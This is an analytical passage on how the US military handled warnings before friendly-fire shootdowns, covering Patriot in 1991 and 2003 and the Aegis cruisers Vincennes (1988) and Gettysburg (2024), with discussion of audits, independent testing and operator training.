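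A Patriot battery's recordings would be a better check, since they could show a canceled shot whatever the crew wrote afterward. But they have to leave the battery before anyone can alter or overwrite them, and someone outside has to review them. Software could flag every track that changed from hostile to friendly, so analysts wouldn't have to search through months of uneventful recordings.

### Independent inspectors and outside reporting lines

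Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army rely less on officers' signatures and more on sampling and audits. If 20 of a squadron's 100 maintenance records are false, an inspector who checks ten at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only two are false, the chance is 19 percent. Sampling can therefore expose habitual lying, but it is unlikely to find a single hidden near miss and can't catch an event that nobody recorded.

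Independent testing led to the cancellation of the Sergeant York air-defense gun. In 1983 Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational testing, whose director reported to the defense secretary rather than the Army. After realistic tests in 1985, the Army said that the gun had performed significantly better than the weapon it was to replace, although some shortcomings remained. The director judged it ineffective at air defense and unsuitable for combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the director's view and canceled the program in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. By then the government had spent more than a billion dollars, according to GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986).

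Inspectors can examine only a small part of what the military does. The inspector general reported that between October 1999 and March 2001, auditors evaluated all the significant elements of 14 of the Pentagon's 906 largest acquisition programs.

In the Osprey case, the mechanic's letter bypassed the squadron, the group and the air wing, all of which had an interest in the aircraft's success. People who report this way need protection, as those who use confidential reporting do. In the six months to September 2001, the Pentagon's inspectors general received 233 complaints of reprisal against whistleblowers. They closed 187 cases and substantiated reprisal in five. Reprisals may have been rare or merely hard to prove. McCorkle complained that the writer had not bothered to sign the letter, but a mechanic could reasonably have decided not to.

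### Why neither secrecy nor publicity is enough

Greater secrecy would not have removed the motives for lying in these cases. Leberman's lies concerned a production decision, and the officials making it could have read his reports even if they had been secret. The officers in the Army study worried about the superiors who evaluated them.

Publishing a false figure spreads it without correcting it, and may also add to the pressure on commanders to improve their numbers. Publicity is more useful when it covers the results of an independent check, but even that may not lead to a lasting fix.

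Twelve years after the Osprey scandal, for example, the inspector general found incomplete or inaccurate readiness reports from all six squadrons it reviewed, and warned that officials could have deployed unprepared squadrons. The Pentagon classified the full report and issued a public summary. The Marines responded that they had deployed the Osprey with combat-ready crews and mission-capable aircraft for six years, according to Breaking Defense's *Marines Brush Off DoD IG Criticisms Of V-22 Readiness Reporting* (2013). In 2015 a reporter obtained the classified report through a Freedom of Information request. Marine officials said that standards had improved but that heavy demand and a lack of resources still caused problems, according to Marine Corps Times' *Osprey readiness a challenge years after troubling report* (2015).

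The 2013 findings concern errors, and the public summary contains no accusation of lying, but a general who relied on the figures would have been misled much as if someone had lied.

Reporting readiness accurately doesn't by itself improve it. From 2020 to 2024, the Osprey's mission-capable rate averaged only 50 percent in the Navy and Air Force and 60 percent in the Marine Corps, Defense One reported. Superiors also have to make it safe to report low numbers. Wong and Gerras suggest that leaders cut the list of requirements and sometimes accept 85 percent compliance. The equivalent for an automated weapon would be to accept a rise in reported false alarms without assuming that the crews had become worse, since they may only have stopped hiding them.

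## Patriot before and after the 2003 shootdowns

Hardly anyone hid Patriot's weaknesses. Testers, exercise staff and an Army psychologist had described most of them before Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Several of these warnings can therefore be traced to the point where each one stopped.

### Three incidents in eleven days

The Army deployed Patriot in the invasion of Iraq mainly to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range rockets that burn their fuel early and then coast along an arc. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed the system's performance for the Pentagon. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

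On March 22, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook the British Tornado ZG710 for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, injuring nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover.

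On April 2, a Patriot missile destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him as he was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns.

CENTCOM concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the downing of White's Navy jet, it found that two batteries and their command center had all identified an incoming missile, and that each one's report had made the others more confident. CENTCOM disciplined nobody, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

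### How a jet becomes a missile on the screen

Patriot's software classifies a target largely by how it moves. The radar records an object's position several times, and the computer uses these positions to work out its altitude, speed and direction. The computer then compares this track with stored rules for each type of target.

Anti-radiation missiles fly toward radars, so a loose rule for recognizing them can also match a jet flying home over a Patriot battery. A valid IFF reply could have corrected the mistake, but the British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed. The Patriot crew had little time to question the classification. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, put the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The British inquiry estimated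 about a minute.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to explain. Hawley (2017) says in *Patriot Wars* that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software, Jeffrey Ding describes how this can happen: when several Patriot radars operate close together and follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks" that look like ballistic missiles.

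A computer can easily extrapolate a ballistic missile's path because only gravity and the air affect the missile once its engine stops. From part of the arc, the computer can estimate where the missile took off and where it will land. It can also calculate launch and impact points for a false track, which has no real missile behind it. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station, cites sources who said the screens showed a missile coming from Iraq toward one of the batteries, Echo. Several batteries were tracking it, and it did not resemble the false tracks crews had seen before.

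If interference between radars created the track, agreement among the batteries was weak evidence that the missile was real, because the same interference could have misled them all.

Hawley believes the crew never knew they had engaged an aircraft. The newer Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In his account, the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and picked up White's jet instead. The public summary of CENTCOM's inquiry says the crews mistook the jet itself for a missile, but does not explain how.

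Accounts also differ on how much of the decision to launch a person made. Hawley says the launch was automatic once an officer had ordered the launchers to be ready. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses found that the operator approved the system's recommendation without independently checking the information, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Recordings might have settled the question, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

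About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen began showing the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it also had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command center and were free to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system enough to do so.

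### The clock error at Dhahran

A software fault had already caused Patriot to fail in the 1991 Gulf War, though that time the system didn't stop a real missile. On February 25, the battery protecting the area around Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, never fired at an incoming Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the cause. After detecting a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and had the radar process signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which Patriot's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. The computer converted this count into seconds using only 24 binary digits, too few to express a tenth of a second precisely.

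The timing error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour since the last restart. After 100 hours it was about 0.34 seconds, and because a Scud moves so fast, GAO calculated that this shifted the range gate by 687 meters. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

| February 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours |
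| 16 | The office released corrected software |
| 21 | The office warned users about "very long run times" |
| 25 | The Scud hit the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reached Dhahran |

The February 21 warning did not specify how long the system could safely run. The office could have calculated this from the Israeli data, which showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours, or 2.5 percent an hour. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, and Patriot would lose its target. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours could have protected Dhahran without new software.

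Officials told GAO that they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. They said the software arrived late because transport was hard to arrange in wartime. Neither explanation involves classification, and the office had written to Patriot users about the fault four days before the attack.

The data came from Israel because American commanders had decided not to use their portable recorders, which they feared might shut the system down. The Army did learn from the timing error, correcting the clock and running an endurance test for other faults that appear after long use. But it apparently didn't learn that it needed good recordings, given the broken recorders in 2003.

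### Warnings before the invasion

Patriot has produced false missile tracks since it was first used in combat. Its first attempted interception of the Gulf War, in January 1991, was a response to a false alarm, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day*. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during that war.

In the months before the 2003 invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missiles on its screens. According to an internal Army briefing accidentally posted on a public website, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Sharing the information could have minimized the problem, according to the passage Riggs quotes. An information paper from USAADASCH (2003), the Army's air defense school, described the same failure to exchange information among units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan.

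The crews in Kuwait soon discovered the problem for themselves. Riggs, embedded with a Patriot battalion there, saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports on the false tracks and said the reports were going to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks, so crews had no safe way to learn what they looked like. A warning from Jordan would mainly have given everyone more time to work on the problem.

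Pilots had less information than the missile crews. White's father told Riggs that the squadron's only warning was the news that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado. White knew enough to want to stay clear of the batteries, but not necessarily that his jet might appear on their screens as a missile. The military's rules for embedded reporters prevented Riggs from publicizing the problem before the war. Secrecy may therefore have kept a useful warning from pilots, although the Army could have told the Navy and Air Force privately.

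The weakness of Mode 4, the older encrypted IFF, had been documented for longer. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, told Government Executive that joint tests as early as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defense systems tried to tell friend from foe. In a 1995 report, he attributed problems in recent tests partly to the services' different message formats and methods of matching radar tracks. After the invasion, the Army's lessons-learned center wrote that too few aircraft had been identified in past exercises and tests in the region. Too many simultaneous queries had overloaded some transponders.

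Hawley's 2007 review says that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot's software putting tracks in the wrong category. It says that developers did not fully correct the fault and that the information never reached operator training or standing procedures. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley could not establish whether anyone had told users about the problems, but wrote that if they had heard, "little effective responsive action was taken."

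Hawley's tests had found problems with an early version of Patriot's controls. He told Ding in 2022 that they were so sensitive an insect landing on them could change the settings. The Army fielded them anyway because, he said, it had already spent the money.

In 1992, Hawley described his concerns about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper and argued with system and training developers, without success. The Army instead reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A specialist on the inquiry team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot." Hawley himself is the source for this account, but research on automation had already described the danger, so he did not need hindsight to make the argument.

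### A puzzle for people with clearances

The Defense Science Board's panel on Patriot met from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but in January 2005 the board published a short summary that describes three shortfalls.

Mode 4 had performed very poorly, which the panel called "not exactly a surprise" because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. The panel wrote that it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve and support" for a robust fix. It wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and set up protected routes for returning aircraft.

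The panel also found that air defense systems did not share information nearly as well as people assumed. A Patriot battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

Finally, Patriot's displays, software and operating methods were suited to heavy missile attack, when operators would need to trust a largely automatic system. The Army had trained them to do so. In Iraq, however, they faced few missiles and an enormous number of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes in software, displays and training.

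These findings are strong evidence against the blockage claim for Mode 4. The panel heard from the Army's inspector general, the Air Force's investigators, Raytheon and a National Security Agency specialist on Mode 4 security, so it was well placed to discover whether the military had left the fault alone because some rule kept the right people from learning about it. The panel instead wrote about a lack of resolve and support, which fits the neglect claim.

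The full report might complicate this conclusion. In March 2004 the Defense Science Board's panel heard a briefing whose title mentioned a ban on moving data into or out of the war zone, and limits in Pentagon rules on matching radar tracks. Only the title is public. If the ban covered Patriot's data, it may have contributed to batteries working alone.

The people who trained Patriot crews could read the report's main recommendations even though the report was classified. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) includes unclassified extracts, among them advice to practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises." An instructor could follow this advice without knowing which radar signal had caused a particular error.

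### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. When flights outnumber missiles by this much, aircraft can make up a large share of the objects that even a very accurate classifier labels as missiles.

Suppose the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties, it would make that mistake about four times. With the nine real missiles, the system would report 13 missiles, nearly a third of which would be friendly aircraft.

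| Aircraft mistaken for missiles | Expected false missiles | Share of all "missiles" that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 4 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 31 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 82 percent |

If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, one error in 10,000 sorties would still have produced about four false missile labels, but these would have made up less than half of one percent of the total. A crew would have been right to trust nearly every missile label. The reliability of a label therefore depends on what is in the sky as well as on the software, and training for a mass attack can teach crews to trust missile labels too much in a war like the one in Iraq.

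The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. The rate per engagement is much higher. American units carried out 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which gave the Army the 18 percent fratricide rate that Hawley cites. Ding also counts the F-16 incident, making it three in 12, or 25 percent. With so few cases, neither percentage measures the risk precisely. Two in 11 is statistically compatible with an underlying rate from about 2 to 52 percent.

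Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that the batteries let six other Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land. Including them changes the calculation somewhat. With 15 real missiles, an error rate of one in 10,000 would make 21 percent of the missile labels false. The true share may have been far higher, since Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, more than nine in ten missile labels were wrong, and the crews must have rejected nearly all of the false ones.

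Rare errors are also difficult to find in peacetime. If an error occurs once in 20,500 flights, a test with 1,000 flights has about a 5 percent chance of revealing it. But testers did see Patriot misclassify aircraft before 2003, so the fault was probably much more common than one would infer from the number of shootdowns.

### What the Army changed

The first remedy may have contributed to the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time for a second look. On April 2, the officer directing the fight from battalion headquarters saw what appeared to be a missile and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

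Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became available. The officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement, which Hawley considered unfair. Commanders had changed a procedure within days of an accident, much faster than most lessons-learned systems that auditors have examined, but the change meant that an order intended only as preparation could cause a launch.

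The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Because a ballistic missile can land before permission arrives, the restriction largely took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

#### Two recommendations and five years of work

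In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defense, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiries' reports, interviewed people and watched crews train. In October the team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it reconsider how much expertise those soldiers needed.

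Hawley recalls in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the team then spent five years helping to put this into practice. One result was a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the standby arrangement. When it is on, the system cannot fire until an operator explicitly consents. Weapon Safe addressed the confusion that Hawley believes led to White's death.

Training proved harder to change. In 2005 and 2006 the Army prepared a unit to test new Patriot software meant to correct problems from the war. Hawley's team saw the unit complete its scheduled training without reaching the required standard. In the test, fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent." The team came under heavy pressure to approve the software anyway and leave the problems for later.

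Army rules made equipment faults easier to pursue than training faults. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the program manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. The evaluator believed it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to reply.

The team also built a demonstration course, in which expert instructors gave crews repeated practice at the skills they lacked. The course went well, and Patriot units became able to get the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. Routine transfers also kept moving operators out of their posts before they became expert. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said that Patriot needed a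 level of operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard."

#### How much lasted

Hawley's 2017 assessment is mixed. He thought the most important improvement was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. More people oversaw each firing decision, and crews practiced incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's labels. But the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough. In tests of new software, the same kinds of mistakes still occurred, especially when events did not follow the script.

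A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews can still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The restriction on engaging aircraft protects those that the software correctly identifies. It would not by itself have protected the two aircraft lost in 2003, because the software classified both as missiles.

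The US military has also been moving from Mode 4 to the newer Mode 5, which the Defense Science Board's panel heard about in February 2004. A transponder without power can't answer in either mode, so the change would not have helped the Tornado if the British inquiry was right about its power failure. It might not have saved White either, because if the crew were firing at a ghost, a friendly reply would have identified his jet without proving that the missile was false.

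More recent public evidence is limited. In 2024 Ding concluded that the Army had improved Patriot's software and displays without changing how it develops and buys them. The F-15E losses over Kuwait in 2026 can't show whether Patriot has improved, because the evidence suggests that a fighter caused them rather than a Patriot battery.

### The Army's case

The U.S. Army (2004) expressed regret for the three deaths, stressed how crowded the battlefield had been, and said that lessons from the war had already improved Patriot. None of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused any damage or deaths, and the Defense Science Board judged the missile defense "a substantial success."

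The Army command responsible for the batteries released its own history describing several operational difficulties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Riggs objected that the official record omitted the false tracks and the misidentification of friendly jets as missiles.

The Army's strongest defense is that hesitation can also kill. A single Scud that got through in 1991 killed more than nine times as many people as the two mistaken shots in 2003 combined. Crews in Kuwait expected missiles with chemical warheads and had seconds to decide. After 1991, Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system, which was understandable given the Scuds they had faced but left them less prepared for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

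### Where the warnings stopped

The warnings failed at different points between discovery and a lasting fix.

| Warning | Who had it | What went wrong | Role of classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock error, February 1991 | The project office and Patriot users | The warning gave no time limit, and the software arrived late | None apparent |
| Weak IFF, from the early 1990s | Testers and exercise staff | Nobody secured a robust fix | None apparent |
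| Tracks in the wrong category, before 2003 | Testers | Developers did not fully correct it, and crews did not train for it | Unclear |
| False missiles in Jordan, before the invasion | The battery there | Units did not share what they had seen | None apparent |
| Crews' lack of expertise, from 2004 | Army leaders, researchers and the Defense Science Board | Training commands did not have to produce a plan | None |

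The Army's most persistent failure to learn came after someone had recorded a problem, when no one with the power to fix it was required to act. That explains why the Army could correct a clock within days but could not reform training in more than a decade. The office responsible for the clock could rewrite the code, but better training depended on several commands and the personnel system, and the evaluator who saw the problem had no authority over any of them.

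Information also failed to pass between units, as it did between Jordan and Kuwait, but poor communication is enough to explain that. Patriot operators hold Secret clearances, so ordinary classification would not have barred them from hearing about the false tracks. If secrecy harmed anyone, it was most likely the pilots, but the public record does not show whether a rule prevented a warning or nobody thought to give one.

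Because of classification, White's family and the public waited more than 20 months for CENTCOM's summary, which didn't explain how the crews had mistaken his jet for a missile. By then, Hawley's team had read the classified inquiries and delivered its recommendations to Vane. Much of the team's work and the Defense Science Board's summary later became public, but crews' training still fell short in 2017.

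## Ships that mistook aircraft, from Vincennes to Gettysburg

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both ships used the Aegis combat system, and their captains fired at aircraft they believed were attacking.

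The Pentagon released its inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown within about seven weeks, with some passages blacked out. Later crews could therefore read about most of what had gone wrong. If the same faults reappeared on *Gettysburg*, classification would be only a small part of the reason.

### The airliner that looked like a fighter

*Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes.

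The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell around the people watching the radar.

Besides its encrypted modes, IFF has simpler ones. Civilian and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but the airliner had no equipment for Mode II, a military mode. The inquiry concluded that the crew probably came to see it as an F-14 in this way:

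1. An operator selected the airliner on his screen and used a separate panel to read its IFF reply.
2. The panel picked up replies only from a chosen distance, and that setting did not follow the airliner. It stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship.
3. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, so a Mode II reply from a military aircraft on the ground could reach the ship.
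4. The operator took this reply for the airliner's. Its code matched one that Iranian F-14s were known to use.

Aegis records showed only the airliner's correct Mode III code. A sailor checked the published flight schedule but reported no such flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

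#### The altitude that nobody checked

The captain received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began calling out that it was descending and speeding up. The airliner was climbing, and it never descended before the missiles hit.

Four screens, each 42 inches square, gave the senior officers their main picture of the battle. They showed each track's position, course and speed but not its current altitude, which an officer had to read from a small display on his own console. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air defense officer for everything else. That officer passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the altitude on his console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.

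The inquiry could not fully explain the petty officer's mistake. He may have misread the console, or others may have mistaken the shrinking distance he called out for altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort information that doesn't fit. One officer said the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the combat center challenged the F-14 label.

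The captain first heard of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited while his ship sent radio warnings, which went unanswered. The inquiry later judged such warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The missiles hit at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Fogarty's superiors disagreed with each other about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe has a point,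 since the captain also believed that the aircraft was an F-14, that it had come from a military airfield, and that it was ignoring his warnings. If Crowe was right, putting altitude on the large screens would not have been enough to save the airliner.

### What the inquiry recommended

Fogarty's recommendations closely matched the errors. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way for the IFF panel to follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted a review of how the Navy trained IFF operators and a study of stress in combat centers.

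He proposed training crews to tell friend from enemy in airspace crowded with civilian traffic. In live missile exercises, for example, some target drones could fly like airliners, with the right IFF codes, close to simulated enemies, so that crews would have to practice holding fire as well as shooting.

Crowe added that the displays should separate crucial information from the rest, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between screens. Crist said he would have the regional command correct its rule, which told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy." The crew had therefore given Flight 655 that label before anyone mentioned an F-14.

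Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He and Crowe said the mistakes did not amount to negligence, and nobody was disciplined. CENTCOM had reported an administrative censure of one person, but Carlucci sent a memo telling it to withdraw the censure. The memo is included in another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The inquiry had faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

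### The first official account

Crowe's first public account was wrong on several important points, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* when the inquiry came out.

| | What Crowe first said | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | About 440 mph when the missiles hit |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | Above 10,000 feet and climbing |
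| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside it |

Crowe may just have repeated what the Navy told him. *Vincennes* had reported an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots (about 510 mph). The airliner fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit it, and investigators believed that one sailor had remembered that reading as earlier than it was.

Data tapes from the Vincennes exposed the crew's error. Couriers carried them to a Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, which signed for them on July 6 and sent its first results on July 8, five days after the shootdown. The Navy could therefore learn what its crew had got wrong while the evidence was still secret, before the public got the corrected account in August.

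The inquiry also recorded, in a single sentence, that *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, which became a central point in later disputes over the official account. The incursion is relevant to how the ship came to be under so much pressure, though not to the IFF mistake. Crowe explained that pressure by holding Iran principally responsible.

### Research on better displays

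After the inquiry, the Navy began a research program in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers studied how teams in combat centers make decisions and developed new training methods and displays. One prototype display showed how a track had moved over time and the evidence for and against its being a threat. Such a display could have helped the *Vincennes* crew, who had evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14 but never saw it all in one place.

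Eight teams of experienced naval officers worked through simulated encounters in crowded coastal waters using their usual displays, with or without the prototype. With the prototype, they noticed more of the important contacts early, needed less discussion to clarify what was happening and took more defensive action against imminent threats.

These results are encouraging, but a captain can take more defensive action and still shoot at the wrong aircraft. To test the prototype against the *Vincennes* mistake, researchers would also need to count how often teams fired at harmless aircraft. The experiment used a prototype in a simulator, so it can't show what the Navy installed on its ships or whether crews kept using it.

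The Aegis displays of the 2020s had other problems. In *Aegis Modernization Program*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported continuing concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display system and the ships' main radar. The tests took place in the fiscal year that ended less than three months before the *Gettysburg* shootdown. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio reporting project, but DOT&E may have tested a different one.

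### The jets that *Gettysburg* took for missiles

*Gettysburg* directed air defense for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group. By December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in just over a year. On December 4, 2025, the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation of the shootdown.

The cruiser was supposed to protect the strike group's ships and aircraft but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It rejoined the group just days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the air strikes the carrier launched that night. A strike group official told investigators he would have liked a joint training voyage "longer than two days," Air Force Times reported.

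#### Three ways to recognize a friendly jet

Besides IFF, *Gettysburg* had two electronic systems that should have helped its crew recognize the returning jets:

- **Link 16** is a radio data network. Each jet uses it to broadcast its own identity and position.
- **Cooperative Engagement Capability**, or CEC, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one set of tracks.

Link 16 had cut out repeatedly in the preceding days. IFF replies sometimes went stale on the screen, and replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted version, sometimes did not appear at all. At other times, IFF replies did not match the CEC tracks. The crew could therefore see no valid reply from a friendly jet that was answering correctly.

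This kind of fault is dangerous because a broken IFF display can look much like a working one that has detected no friendly aircraft. A crew that knows about the fault can ignore the missing reply. But the people on duty that night did not know, partly because the faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told the new operators about the IFF malfunction.

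#### From the air strikes to the second missile

The following rough account of the evening comes mostly from Air Force Times. The ship fired while it was still December 21 in Greenwich time, which the Navy uses.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches its air strikes. Not every unit has received the air defense plan |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
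| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders send strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain is surprised and calls his superiors |
| Before the shots | The crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed. It labels two returning jets "unknown," then takes them for anti-ship missiles |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | *Gettysburg* fires two missiles |
| The next few minutes | The strike group's watch officer gives no order to cease fire for almost five minutes |

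TWZ reports that *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar at the time.

The two crew members of the leading jet saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet considered ejecting, but the pilot accelerated and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The ship had also tracked another friendly jet as a threat, but did not fire at it.

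Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information the ship had, and that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They said the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet, though he would have had to act very quickly because the missiles left about a minute apart.

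Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also blamed the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The officers in 2024 believed equipment that was giving them a false picture, which is nearly the reverse of the *Vincennes* error in 1988, when officers believed their colleagues instead of Aegis, which had the right altitude.

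If the Navy had learned from *Vincennes* only that crews should trust the display, the *Gettysburg* mistake would have become more likely. A more useful rule for both cases would require crews, before firing, to check the label against a source that doesn't share its faults. The altitude readout was such a source on *Vincennes*. The *Gettysburg* crew could have radioed the carrier to ask whether all its jets had landed, though this would have helped only if there was time and the carrier answered correctly. The carrier and the cruiser were giving aircrews conflicting information that night.

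### Which faults came back

| Cause | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | The large screens did not show altitude | IFF replies were stale or missing on screen | Poor display of crucial information recurred, but the fault was new |
| Identification | The crew gave the airliner another aircraft's IFF reply | IFF failed to mark friendly jets as friendly | Misleading IFF recurred, for a different reason |
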